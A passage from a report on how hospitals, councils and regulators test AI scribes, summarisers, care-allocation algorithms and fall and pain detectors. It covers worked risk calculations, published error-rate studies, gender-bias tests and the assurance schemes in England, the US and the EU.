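To test the scribe, the maker records 600 scripted consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy, with a range of accents and background noise. A person or a simple program then checks each note for the allergy. An LLM judge would be a poor choice, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that such judges detect omissions little better than chance. If the allergy is missing from 6 of the 600 notes, the failure rate is 1%, with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 2.2%.

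The hospital can now estimate the remaining risk. In 100,000 consultations a year, patients mention an allergy in 5,000, and the scribe drops 50 of them. Doctors notice and restore 30, which leaves 20 signed notes without the allergy. For 18 of those patients, the allergy is already in the record, so the prescribing software will warn the doctor. That leaves two patients a year without protection. If one in 20 such patients later receives the drug, the hospital can expect one dangerous prescription every ten years.

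If the scribe could overwrite the allergy list with "nil known", the software would have no recorded allergy to warn about, and the hospital could expect one dangerous prescription a year. The maker would have to cut its failure rate from 1% to 0.1% to make up for this one setting. A maker cannot know how every hospital will configure its records, so the hospital needs its own safety case.

Safety officers usually rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard and combine them in a matrix. A hazard that could kill a patient but is unlikely to do so typically falls in the middle of the scale, where the officer has to argue that reducing the risk further is impractical. The weakest part of this officer's argument would be the assumption that doctors restore 30 of the 50 allergies. If they restored none, the hospital could expect a dangerous prescription every four years. The hospital could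 test the assumption by planting omissions, as described earlier.

### What NHS England asks of scribe suppliers

NHS England's public *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 scribe suppliers. To join, a supplier submits a standard NHS assessment of its technology, which includes DCB0129, and evidence that the product has brought benefits in the NHS setting where the supplier wants to sell it. It also sends a video of the product in use and a document about performance and monitoring. NHS England checks that the submission is complete but does not endorse the product.

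The entry requirements are not entirely clear. NHS England's notice inviting applications, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, still calls for Class I device status, even though the MHRA now says some scribes are not devices. The buyers' guidance calls for registration only "as applicable".

That guidance, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, leaves most of the checking to the buyer. It advises hospitals to:

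- ask the supplier for its rates of errors and omissions, validated by the kind of clinicians who will use the product
- read the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report
- define their own measures of accuracy
- check that the scribe works for people with different accents
- audit notes regularly, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the maker.

A pilot may last up to four months and does not exempt the supplier from any requirement. The July letter adds that contracts should let hospitals check performance when the supplier updates the AI model.

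According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, national planning rules direct hospitals to deploy ambient scribes "at pace", but example hazard logs and safety cases were still in preparation in May 2026. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals, where it considers the safety implications "not fully understood" (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*, 2026).

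### How often scribes make mistakes

A hospital looking for the error rate of AI scribes will find figures from under 2% to over 30%. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians in California rate draft notes from their own visits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes. *One note in three* also cites two studies with links to scribe vendors, by Asgari and colleagues and by Bergman and colleagues. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports on tests of 20 scribes that the province approved.

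| Study | What it examined | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits in 2024 | The physician who saw the patient | Omissions in 18% of notes, invented content in 11.5%, a potentially serious error in 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | At least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes |
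| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences in notes written by a language model | 50 doctors | Invented content in 1.47% of sentences |
| Bergman and colleagues | 385 consultations in five countries | An automated reviewer and, separately, clinicians | Errors in 24.4% of notes according to the reviewer, 6.2% according to the clinicians |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Two simulated consultations for each of 20 scribes | Medical professionals | 9 scribes invented content and 12 recorded the wrong drug |

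Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing invented content, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing some. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise either figure for the same product.

The reviewer's strictness matters even more. Fox and colleagues had a language model review 1,295 suspected errors twice, changing only its instructions. It upheld 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. A hospital can therefore compare two suppliers' error rates only if someone measured both the same way.

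The 31.3% figure came from a strict standard. Clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 verified failures. One of them also judged all nine suspected errors in a sample the AI reviewers had rejected to be genuine. However, the scribes had no access to patient records, and excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. Failures were concentrated in allergies and medicines, among other areas, which makes the hazard in the worked example realistic. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The researchers work at Composo, an AI evaluation company that benefits if hospitals worry about such errors, but they published every finding with its evidence.

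Taylor and colleagues relied on physicians' memories of their visits rather than recordings, so some omissions probably went unnoticed. They found that physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. This does not prove carelessness, since 68% of the rated notes had no reported problems.

Doctors' notes contain mistakes too. A vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. In a Veterans Health Administration study of 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, described by UW Medicine (2026), the clinicians' notes scored higher for all five simulated visits. The gap was widest in a visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and scribes 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. But the clinicians worked from recordings, without a patient in front of them, so they may have done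 better than they would in a busy clinic.

Ontario's tests of AI scribes had little influence on which ones the province approved. Accuracy made up 4% of a supplier's score, while a presence in the province made up 30%. The province set no minimum mark for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on it and still win approval. Suppliers also produced the notes themselves, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

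Will Falk, a consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the errors of 2024-era AI scribes were already known and that serious deployments assume clinicians will review the notes. The first point is fair, though the newer products that Fox and colleagues tested still got medicines and allergies wrong. The second depends on how well clinicians review the notes, which Ontario did not test.

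### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises inpatients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals, in breach of the state's consumer protection law. At least four large Texas hospitals had been supplying patient data to the product.

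Paxton announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if the company advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

The settlement did not establish the true error rate, and the state published no measurement of its own. The case shows how much a claimed error rate can depend on which errors count as severe. In the California study, 11.5% of notes contained invented content, 2.5% contained invented content that physicians rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity, and 0.8% contained invented content rated 5. Even the lowest figure is more than 800 times the rate Pieces advertised, though the study tested a different kind of product. By Kaur's calculation,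 described earlier, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 tests without a failure to support its claim.

Consumer law was applied only after hospitals had started using the product. Before it buys, a hospital can ask for the same information by requiring the supplier to define each advertised error rate in the contract and disclose the method used to calculate it.

### American schemes and ISO/IEC 42001

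American hospitals have no equivalent of DCB0160, but private bodies have begun to fill the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advise hospitals to set up AI governance, protect patients' data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially and train staff. The guidance is voluntary, and they said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

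URAC, another private accreditor, launched an accreditation for healthcare AI in 2025, with one track for developers and another for organisations that use AI. Both focus on governance, such as how a developer manages risk or how a clinic oversees the tools it has bought.

Federal rules have given hospitals some access to test results. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive decision-support tool they supply, including how they tested it and whether anyone validated it externally. If the rule had existed earlier, it could have helped hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model ask better questions. It would probably not cover a scribe that only drafts notes. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a deregulation package, so hospitals may not be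 able to rely on them when buying tools.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate applies to the management system, not the product. A company could hold one while selling an AI scribe that omits one allergy in 100, provided it had a working process for finding and dealing with such errors.

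| Scheme | Does an assessor test the system's behaviour? | Does an assessor read the maker's test results? | Does an assessor check management procedures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | No, though the maker or hospital may do so | The hospital's safety officer should, in the maker's safety case | Mainly the organisation's own safety officer |
| NHS scribe registry | No, but suppliers submit a video | NHS England checks only that the documents are complete | No |
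| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No, they advise hospitals to monitor their tools | They expect hospitals to ask for them | Yes, under the proposed certification |
| URAC accreditation | No | Possibly, as evidence of a developer's procedures | Yes |
| Federal disclosure rule | No | Hospitals can read the disclosed information | Partly, through the maker's risk management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Possibly, as a sample of the company's records | Yes |

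None of these schemes includes an independent test of the product. Good procedures make it more likely that someone has tested a scribe properly, but a hospital that wants to know how often the scribe leaves allergies out of its notes still has to find that result or measure it itself.

### Whether hospitals can do this work

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. Those that answered reported 14,747 deployments of digital products. Where safety data were available, only 17.3% of deployments had safety cases under both standards, and 70.1% had none. No central body monitors compliance. These figures cover all digital health products, not just AI, and a missing safety case does not prove that a product is dangerous.

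Staffing partly explains this. NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent safety officers and 107 products, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. That allows less than three working days per product per year. Many officers also had other duties, so the real figure is probably lower.

In the United States, the American Hospital Association argues in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that suppliers must be responsible for the continuing quality of their tools, because hospitals often cannot see how the tools work. It adds that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for governance and monitoring, and that many have not adopted AI as a result. But the association also asks the FDA not to apply its monitoring standards to administrative tools or exempt decision support tools. Hospitals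 would then have to monitor those products themselves, including hospitals that may lack the staff to do so.

Hospitals can arguably do it because a basic check takes little time. Physicians in the California pilot needed a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form for each note, or less than four hours for all 356, not counting the time to read them. Even a small hospital could manage that, though most of the physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite reminders. Local checks can also find problems that no supplier's test would reveal, such as a noisy consulting room or a scribe that can overwrite the allergy list.

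However, a small audit will usually miss rare errors. If patients mention an allergy in 5% of consultations, a random sample of 200 notes will include about ten that should record one. A scribe that drops 1% of allergies has about a 90% chance of recording all ten. The hospital would learn whether the scribe often makes things up, but almost nothing about how often it omits allergies, the hazard most likely to kill someone.

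This suggests dividing the work between a central assessor and individual hospitals. Oskrochi's team recommends combining central assessment with local risk management, and wants the Care Quality Commission to enforce the standards. The readiness toolkit proposed by the National Commission would help hospitals judge their own preparations, but it would not test products for them. A national laboratory could record the 600 allergy consultations once and run them through all 30 scribes on the NHS registry, producing 18,000 notes that a program could check for missing allergies. Each hospital could then spend its three days testing how a scribe works with its own microphones, staff and record system.

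## Social care

Social care is practical help for people who need it because of age, disability, illness or danger at home. Care workers help people wash, dress and eat, in their own homes or in care homes. Social workers assess what help a person needs and protect children and adults from abuse and neglect (safeguarding). AI products in this sector write up visits, estimate how much care someone should get, and watch for falls.

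A hospital can check whether an AI scribe omits allergies by comparing its notes with recordings, but many outcomes in social care have no agreed right answer to check against. Suppose bedroom sensors show that an 85-year-old woman who values her independence gets up four times a night, and the software recommends an extra visit. Two competent social workers could disagree about whether the visit would protect her or intrude on her. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing based on discussions with councils and suppliers, reports that time savings are easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing or fairness.

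Social care records are mostly narrative. "She manages well with her daughter's help" and "she cannot wash without her daughter" could describe the same morning, but the second makes a stronger case for paid care. A summary can therefore mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

Many of the people affected also cannot easily complain. A man with advanced dementia won't report that a sensor missed his fall, a child may never see her file, and someone who depends on a carer may be afraid to object. A care home therefore learns very little about its software from a lack of complaints.

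Most AI tools in social care have no medical purpose. Care England, which represents care providers, notes that many operate outside medical device rules and so get less scrutiny.

Researchers can measure something like dignity by asking people. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman and colleagues randomly assigned carers in England to read about a care assessment with handwritten notes, with AI notes that a social worker checked, or with AI notes and no mention of a check. Meers reported in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that ratings fell on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. Checked AI notes scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency but lower on privacy and on whether the person was treated as a person and not just a case. The carers were reacting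 to an imagined assessment, so their views may differ from those of the person being assessed.

### Sex differences in summaries

Social workers who are short of time may read only a summary of a long case file. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether language models' summaries describe men and women differently. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London council and used a language model to make a second version of each with the person's sex changed. Rickman then removed pairs that differed in other ways and records in which the change would make no sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

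BART and T5, two models from 2019 that served as a baseline, showed some differences between the sexes. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, showed none on any measure. Gemma, which Google released the same year, showed the most. The table gives some of the word counts from Gemma's summaries.

| Words | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
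| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The gap in physical health terms is less than 5%, but some pairs of summaries differed much more. Given the same record of an 84-year-old living alone, Gemma wrote that the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but described the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones in the output of all four models, so Gemma mostly left out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men.

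The study also shows why testers need to check their measuring tools. Rickman considered three programs that score the tone of a text and first ran them on the original pairs, which were identical except for sex. One program scored the male and female versions differently, so Rickman dropped it, because its bias would have looked like bias in the summaries.

Rickman did not measure whether social workers would offer women less care after reading Gemma's summaries. The records were also short and came from one council. Still, one remark about unwise decisions could change how a social worker treats the person. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times about women and 5 times about men, though this difference could be chance.

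Both 2024 models are small and old by current standards. Newer models may well do better, but Llama 3 and Gemma came out within months of each other and gave opposite results, so a recent release date is poor evidence of equal treatment. A review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias detected it, though the tasks varied and most of the models were older. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that councils have no detailed information on how AI transcription tools compare on bias or accuracy.

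### A paired test on one care record

A council could run a small version of Rickman's test itself. It could take the record of an 84-year-old who lives alone, has fallen twice and cannot get in or out of the bath without help, and make a copy, changing only "Mrs" to "Mr" and "she" to "he". The software would summarise each version 50 times. Someone would then hide the names and pronouns, and a checker would count how many summaries mention the bath.

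The checker finds it in 46 of the 50 summaries about the man (92%) and 37 of the 50 about the woman (74%). The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 32.

The repeats are essential because two summaries can differ by chance. If the software mentioned the bath 83% of the time for both sexes, one summary of each version would still differ from the other on this point 28% of the time. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* used the same approach on 50 heart patients' notes, with 10,000 prompts to GPT-4o, an average of 100 for each version of each note.

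The council has good evidence that sex affected how this software summarised this record, because only the sex changed. Comparing the files of real men and women could not establish that, because the two groups also differ in age, illness and living arrangements.

The council would need many records to show that the software treats women worse in general, because another record might show no gap or the opposite one. Suppose it has the software summarise both records in each of 600 pairs once, and checks whether the summaries mention one important need. The two summaries agree in 480 pairs. Only the man's summary mentions the need in 75 pairs, and only the woman's does in 45. If sex made no difference, the 120 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Women's summaries would mention the need in 30 fewer of the 600 pairs,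 or 5 percentage points less often.

A difference also does not prove that anyone would get less care, because the social worker may read the full file, or visit and see the bath. The council could test this by randomly giving social workers one version or the other and comparing the hours they recommend. Some differences may be appropriate because a few conditions have different likely causes in men and women, but this does not apply to needing help with a bath.

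Finding no difference would not rule out bias in the summaries. If social workers already describe women's needs more gently, both copies will contain that wording, and a summary that treats both sexes alike will still repeat it. The test also covers only sex. Ethnicity is harder to change because a new surname may be too weak a cue, while changing the person's language or diet could change the care they need. To test for accents, the council would need people with different accents to read the same script aloud.

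### AI transcription in social work

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI, published a study of AI transcription tools, social work's equivalent of ambient scribes. The study was based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. One of these tools was used by 85 local authorities in 2025, according to Parker, an associate director of the institute.

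Most interviewees were enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in the CELCIS webinar that some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes.

Social workers also described serious errors. One tool wrote that a person had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The social worker noticed the error and removed it. Other drafts named the wrong people, or discussed pets and the weather when the important matter was a child's distress at her parents' arguments. One social worker called the language that her tool used about children "horrific". An accuracy score would not detect such language, because a sentence can be correct and still demean the child who reads it years later.

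Some social workers spent two minutes checking each draft, while others checked line by line and saved no time. Nobody interviewed reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Either some people overestimate how well they check, or the careful ones were more willing to be interviewed.

Interviews can establish that a type of error happens but not how often. The councils' own evaluations mostly don't measure this either, because they focus on time saved. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, reported savings of up to nine hours a week per worker in its pilot, and requires staff to edit every note. Bruff found that some better-resourced councils had run much fuller evaluations, which included people with experience of care. The scribe error rates from clinics described earlier may not apply to a conversation between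 a social worker and a frightened child.

Some tools now make inferences as well as transcribe, and Lacey reports concern that staff cannot always tell what the person said from what the software inferred. If a man says he hasn't felt like cooking and the draft describes him as "neglecting himself", the software has added a safeguarding judgement. A tester can count such additions by marking every statement in the draft that has no counterpart in the recording.

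### Software that sets hours and length of care

The best-known disputes over AI and algorithms in social care are American. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set home-care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. The algorithm sorted people into groups based on answers from an assessment, and each group had a fixed allowance of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

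Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and during the litigation it emerged that the software did not handle diabetes properly and miscoded cerebral palsy, which mostly reduced people's hours. An assessor had also recorded an amputee as having no foot problems because his foot was missing. In 2018 a judge blocked the system because the state had not given the public proper notice, not because the hours were wrong.

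Simple tests would have caught some of these faults without agreement on the right number of hours. A tester could add a serious condition to a record, or change "painful foot" to "amputated foot", and check that the hours do not fall. Two assessors could visit the same person independently to see whether the hours depended on who came. These tests could not have settled whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs, because that depends on how much help the state thinks a disabled person is owed.

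Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. After a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that the system was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it collected to build the formula because they were incomplete or plainly wrong. A test on a new, representative sample could have shown whether the remaining records still reflected the people whose budgets the formula set.

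The nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient who has left hospital for a nursing home will need to stay, by comparing them with a database of earlier patients. In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth, the insurer whose subsidiary supplied the tool, alleging that it used the tool to stop paying for care too early. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims but let two, based on the insurance contract, go ahead.

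The families' lawyers alleged an error rate of 90% because that share of appealed refusals was reversed. They also said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be far below 90%. It could also be high, since many patients were too ill to appeal.

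UnitedHealth could not prove the tool accurate by showing that stays usually matched its predictions. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If staff end payment on the predicted day, most patients will leave around then, and the tool will look accurate however ill they are. Average error can also mislead. If one patient needs 10 days and a similar one needs 24, predicting 17 days for both gives an average error of zero, but the second patient loses a week of care.

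A more useful test would take a random sample of patients and ask independent clinicians, who had not seen the prediction, when each patient could safely leave. It would then track which patients fell, died or went back to hospital. It would also have to include the staff, because their review is supposed to correct the software and a target of 1% leaves little room for it.

### Fall and pain detection

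Falls are easier to define than independence but hard to detect in real life. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, tested 13 published algorithms on movement recordings from 29 real falls. The algorithms detected 57% of the falls on average, far fewer than in tests where volunteers fell on purpose. In one day's recordings from three people, they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

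Results in a nursing home were worse. In *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, Lipsitz and colleagues (2016) gave 62 residents a wearable detector. It detected 17 (19%) of the 89 falls that staff recorded. About 87% of its alerts were counted as false, though a few of these may have been real falls that staff missed. Newer products use cameras, radar or microphones and may do much better, but buyers should still ask whether the maker tested them on real falls by frail people.

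A fall detector that catches most falls can still overwhelm care home staff with false alarms. Suppose 40 residents have 70 falls a year between them, and a sensor detects 63. If it raises one false alarm per resident per week, staff will answer 2,080 false alarms a year, and only 3% of all alarms will be real. Tired night staff may start to respond more slowly, or switch the sensor off. The maker should therefore report false alarms per resident per week as well as the share of falls detected, and measure how quickly staff respond after several months of use.

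Pain detection is harder to test because the answer it is checked against is a judgement. PainChek, an app for people who cannot describe their pain, combines a phone camera's analysis of the face with a carer's answers to a checklist. In a 2018 study, its developers reported that the app detected 96% of cases of pain and correctly ruled out pain in 91% of the rest. With a 9% false alarm rate, checking 30 pain-free residents twice a day would produce about five false alarms daily, and some of those residents might get painkillers that make them drowsy and more likely to fall.

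The developers used the Abbey Pain Scale as their reference, which a carer fills in by watching the resident. The study therefore measured the agreement between two ways of observing people, and both could miss pain in someone whose face moves little, such as a person with Parkinson's disease. Residents who can still say whether they are in pain would provide better evidence, though they may show pain differently from those who can't.

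All monitoring also has drawbacks that detection rates don't measure. Lacey reports concerns about privacy, about cameras that families install, and about whether people with limited mental capacity can agree to being watched. Even a bedroom camera that detected every fall could be wrong for someone who would rather take the risk than be watched.

### What regulators ask for

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which assesses providers rather than products, published its first formal statement on AI in May 2026. *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* requires providers to monitor and evaluate AI outputs continuously, train their staff, tell people about AI's role in their care, and ensure that results are accurate across different groups. An inspector could therefore ask a care home how it knows that its fall detector works. But the statement sets no measure, sample size or pass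 mark, and using AI does not by itself raise or lower a provider's rating.

English guidance has grown quickly since then. In September 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), which advises care providers on care planning, sensors, chatbots and facial recognition for pain. On 20 November the Department for Education issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) jointly with the health department. It covers children's and adults' services and is primarily for local authorities. It is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duty to test anything.

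Some of this thinking came from a University of Oxford project. In February 2024, thirty organisations and individuals from the sector met at the university and agreed a statement on generative AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) published it, and said in October 2026 that the project's outputs had become part of official government guidance. The statement puts human rights, trusting relationships, autonomy and wellbeing at the centre of responsible use, and lists failure to check outputs among the risks. These aims are sensible, but a council could endorse them all without knowing how often its AI summariser fails to mention that a woman has dementia.

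In Scotland, *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) calls for "robust local assurance" of AI scribes and notes that the UK has no law specific to AI. In Ireland, the health and social care regulator HIQA published the country's first national guidance on AI in these services in 2026.

The EU's AI Act goes further and treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The maker's testing and accuracy duties, described earlier, apply from December 2027. A public body must assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it, and those affected can ask for an explanation of a decision.

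The Act leaves three gaps. The maker of such a system assesses its own compliance, without a notified body. A system that only does preparatory work may be exempt from the high-risk rules unless it profiles people, and the maker of a summariser could argue that its product only does preparatory work. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a fixed formula like the one in Arkansas might not count as AI, although it can cut someone's care just as sharply.

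| System | Who asks for test results in England | Who asks for them in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and summaries | No regulator | No regulator, unless the tool counts as high-risk |
| Hours and budgets | No regulator | The Act requires tests from December 2027, but the maker checks itself |
| Fall alarms with no medical purpose | No regulator | No regulator |
| Pain detection | Device regulators, as it has a medical purpose | Device regulators, as it has a medical purpose |

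The NHS safety standards described earlier also apply to some software that care providers use, but no regulator routinely collects the results. In the United States, Medicare rules in force since 2024 require private insurers to consider each patient's circumstances rather than rely on an algorithm alone, but do not require them to publish how often the algorithm is wrong. States can still set home-care hours by formula, and lawsuits have been the main check on these formulas.

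The government has commissioned the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on treatments and technologies, to write a common evidence standard for digital care products in England. *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026) explains that much existing evidence comes from suppliers, and that buyers often rely on demonstrations and word of mouth. NICE expects to publish the standard in spring 2027. It is meant to guide developers and buyers, so its effect will depend on whether councils refuse to buy products that don't meet it.

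Small care providers may struggle to use even a good framework. The Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog* warns that providers in richer areas are more likely to be able to buy the best products and use them well, which could widen the gap in quality. A council that pays for care in dozens of homes could run paired tests and count false alarms for all of them, as a national laboratory could for hospitals.
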